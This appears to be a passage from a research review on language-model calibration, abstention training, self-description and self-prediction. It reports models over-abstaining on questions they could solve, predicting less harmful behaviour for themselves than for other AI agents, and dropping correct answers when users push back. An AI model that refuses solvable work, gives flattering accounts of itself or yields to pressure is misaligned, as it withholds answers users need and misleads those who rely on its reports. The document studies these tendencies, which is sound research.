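Other researchers directly train the choice of whether to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model should ideally answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a trained model may not reach this ideal. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also scores the decision to answer or say "I don't know", and contrasts this with methods that train the confidence estimate.

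Damani and colleagues compared the two approaches, so their study also tests whether training a model's choices changes what it says. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is the TruthRL scheme on a different scale. They then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.50 after training for right answers alone and 0.69 after training on confidence. The calibration error hardly improved, at 0.31 compared with 0.37 after training for right answers alone.

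This result is what we would expect if the model had learned only whether its chances of being right were above or below 50%. That would help it rank its answers but not choose between stating 60% and 90% confidence. The result is direct evidence that training a model's choices about its own knowledge can improve what it says, though it comes from one comparison in a fairly small model.

Training on abstention can also change a model's behaviour without changing what it knows. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and a model is right 60% of the time. Answering everything loses 1.2 points per question on average, so training pushes the model towards abstaining. It should still answer a question it has a 90% chance of getting right, which earns 0.45 points on average. But if one shared tendency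 controls whether it answers, the model will stop giving those answers too.

Once a model rarely answers, training does little to make it answer more often. If the model answers with probability a, the effect of the reward on its tendency to answer contains the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The pull towards the original model, a standard safeguard in this kind of training, contains the same factor. In experiments by Che and colleagues, models stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions that they could still solve.

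Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, then withholding answers whose stated confidence is below a threshold. The model's stated confidence then determines whether users get an answer, but a rule outside the model enforces this, so it is no evidence that the model's own choices would follow its stated confidence.

### Describing a tendency after learning it

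Training a model to take risks can change how it describes itself. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in a particular way and found that the models could then describe the behaviour, although the training included no self-descriptions. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk experiment with Gemma 2 9B. They trained it to make risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. They then asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, how its training had affected its choices between lotteries, and how risk-seeking it was from 0 to 100. They classified all of its replies as matching the trained behaviour.

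A very small change was enough to produce the same 100%, either training a minimal add-on to one layer or adding a single steering vector to the activations. One version of this vector was optimised only to make the replies in the training set more likely. The effect was fairly specific to risk, since steering vectors from training on insecure code produced matching replies about risk only about 11% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues do not give a rate for Gemma before training or after training on safe choices, so the 100% does not show how much the risky training added.

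Some of the replies have a simpler explanation. Asking a model whether it prefers risk or safety gives it a choice between the two, so a model that has learned to pick the risky option might say "risk" for the same reason it picks a gamble, without describing itself. The question about lotteries is better because it is about what the training did. One could also ask the trained model what a different model would choose. If it called every model risk-seeking, it would have learned an association with risk rather than a fact about itself.

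Appetite for risk is more a matter of caution than of confidence. A model that learns to gamble may become less cautious and call itself bold, but neither change shows how often it thinks it is right.

### Predictions about oneself and about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compare models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about other AI agents, for ordinary tendencies rather than newly trained ones. They ran nine behavioural tests on nine models, three of which they tested both with and without reasoning. One test measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. The models predicted their own rates and, in separate requests, those of "capable AI agents in general".

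Across the tests, a model's predictions about itself had an average correlation of 0.04 with its behaviour when it had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it saw the exact questions. Predictions about AI agents in general, made from the same questions, did about as well, at 0.28. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way to pushback in any subject.

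Accurate predictions are not always evidence of self-knowledge either. On tests of ability, the models largely found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. A model could therefore predict its accuracy by subject quite well just by knowing which subjects AI systems usually find hard.

These results need not conflict with the experiment on risk. Gemma had learned one strong tendency, and a single vector reproduced its effect on what the model said about itself. Such a vector can act whenever the model runs, including when it answers questions about itself. Blandfort and Pawar studied how the rate of a behaviour varies between situations. They suggest that this rate is not represented in any single run of the model, so the model would have nothing to report.

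They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, to see whether self-prediction can be taught. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised. But the training also changed their behaviour, and did not bring it closer to what the models said, so their new predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

### Giving models their own scores

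An experimenter can also tell a model how accurate it has been, without changing its parameters. The *MIRROR* benchmark (Wang, 2026) tests whether models act on this information. Sixteen models answered questions from eight domains, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social understanding. Wang measured their behaviour through five "channels", each in a separate conversation.

| Channel | What the model does |
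|---|---|
| Wager | Bets 1 to 10 points on its answer, and wins or loses that number |
| Opt-out | Answers for +3 or −1, or skips for a certain +1 |
| Choice of difficulty | Takes a harder question for +5 or −3, or an easier one for +1 or 0 |
| Tools | Answers alone, or asks for a calculator, a search, an expert or a review |
| Free answer | Replies normally, while a program measures length and hedging |

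Agreement between channels on which questions a model found hard was weak. In the eight models with enough data, the average rank correlation between channels ranged from −0.06 to 0.36, and only one model was above 0.17. The payoffs may explain part of this. A bet of w points has an expected gain of w(2p − 1), where p is the probability of being right, so a model that maximises points should bet the same 10 points at any confidence above 50%. Still, the weak agreement suggests that a single channel is a poor measure of a model's overall behaviour.

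In the main experiment, each task had two parts that needed different skills, and the model could do a part itself or pass it on. Wang measured confident failures, the share of parts in a model's weaker domains that it attempted alone and got wrong.

| Condition | Confident failures |
|---|---|
| No information about its accuracy | 0.600 |
| Its own scores | 0.605 |
| Its own scores and an instruction about how to act | 0.514 |
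| An outside system enforces limits based on the scores | 0.143 |

Giving models their scores made no significant difference (p = 0.90). Adding the instruction lowered failures significantly, but no condition had the instruction without the scores, so it is unclear whether the scores contributed. In the last row, the outside system made the decision instead of the models, so the large drop does not reflect a change in their own decisions.

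Wang concludes that the models have some self-knowledge but fail to act on it. The models may also have failed to connect the scores with the tasks. A low score in spatial reasoning helps a model only if it recognises that part of a task is spatial. The scores may have had some effect, since the share of parts that models passed on rose from 10% to 15% in a separate average over 11 models.

Another experiment gave models feedback on one domain and then compared their bets there with their bets in an unrelated domain. For most models the difference was close to zero. This is only weak evidence that the models ignore feedback about their own accuracy, because a model whose confidence drops from 90% to 60% after bad feedback still has no reason to bet less.

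Wang is the only author and works independently, and some figures in the April 2026 text are inconsistent. The headline reduction in confident failures is 76%, from 0.600 to 0.143, but a table comparing benchmarks gives 62%. The 62% matches another passage, in which failures fall from 562 to 214 per 1,000 tasks. The highest failure rate without information is 0.937 in the text but 1.000, for DeepSeek-V3, in the results table, and the 16 rates in that table average about 0.66, not 0.600. About 28% of the records for the task parts are also missing because requests to the models failed. The finding that scores alone made no difference is therefore more credible than any exact failure rate.

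### Interventions on trust in sight

In text models, there is more evidence that changing a model's choices changes what it says than the reverse, though the most striking case involves appetite for risk, not accuracy. Steering Gemma 4 along a stated-confidence direction did change how often it abstained, but steering acts on an internal state and not on the model's words alone. None of the training or feedback experiments above used images, so they don't test whether either effect occurs for a model's trust in its own visual perception.

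Such tests could use Xiao and colleagues' calibration training, which already changes the confidence that a vision-language model states in what it sees. A researcher could measure how much weight the model gives to images, relative to text, before and after this training. A second copy, trained only to give right answers, would show how much of any change came from practice with images. If the same estimate drives both stated confidence and reliance on images, a model that learned to state less confidence about street signs but not about colours should also defer to captions more often for signs but not for colours.

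To test whether changing what a model does changes what it says, a researcher could use Deng and colleagues' training with misleading text, which greatly improved LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy when the text was false. Before and after the training, the researcher could ask the model to predict how many of 100 pictures without captions it would read correctly, and how many another vision-language model would. The researcher would also have to measure the model's accuracy on those pictures, because the training might make the model better at reading images as well as more reliant on them. If accuracy stayed the same and only the model's prediction about itself rose, learning to rely on images would have changed what it says about its own ability to read them. If both predictions rose equally, the training would more likely have changed what the model says about vision models in general.
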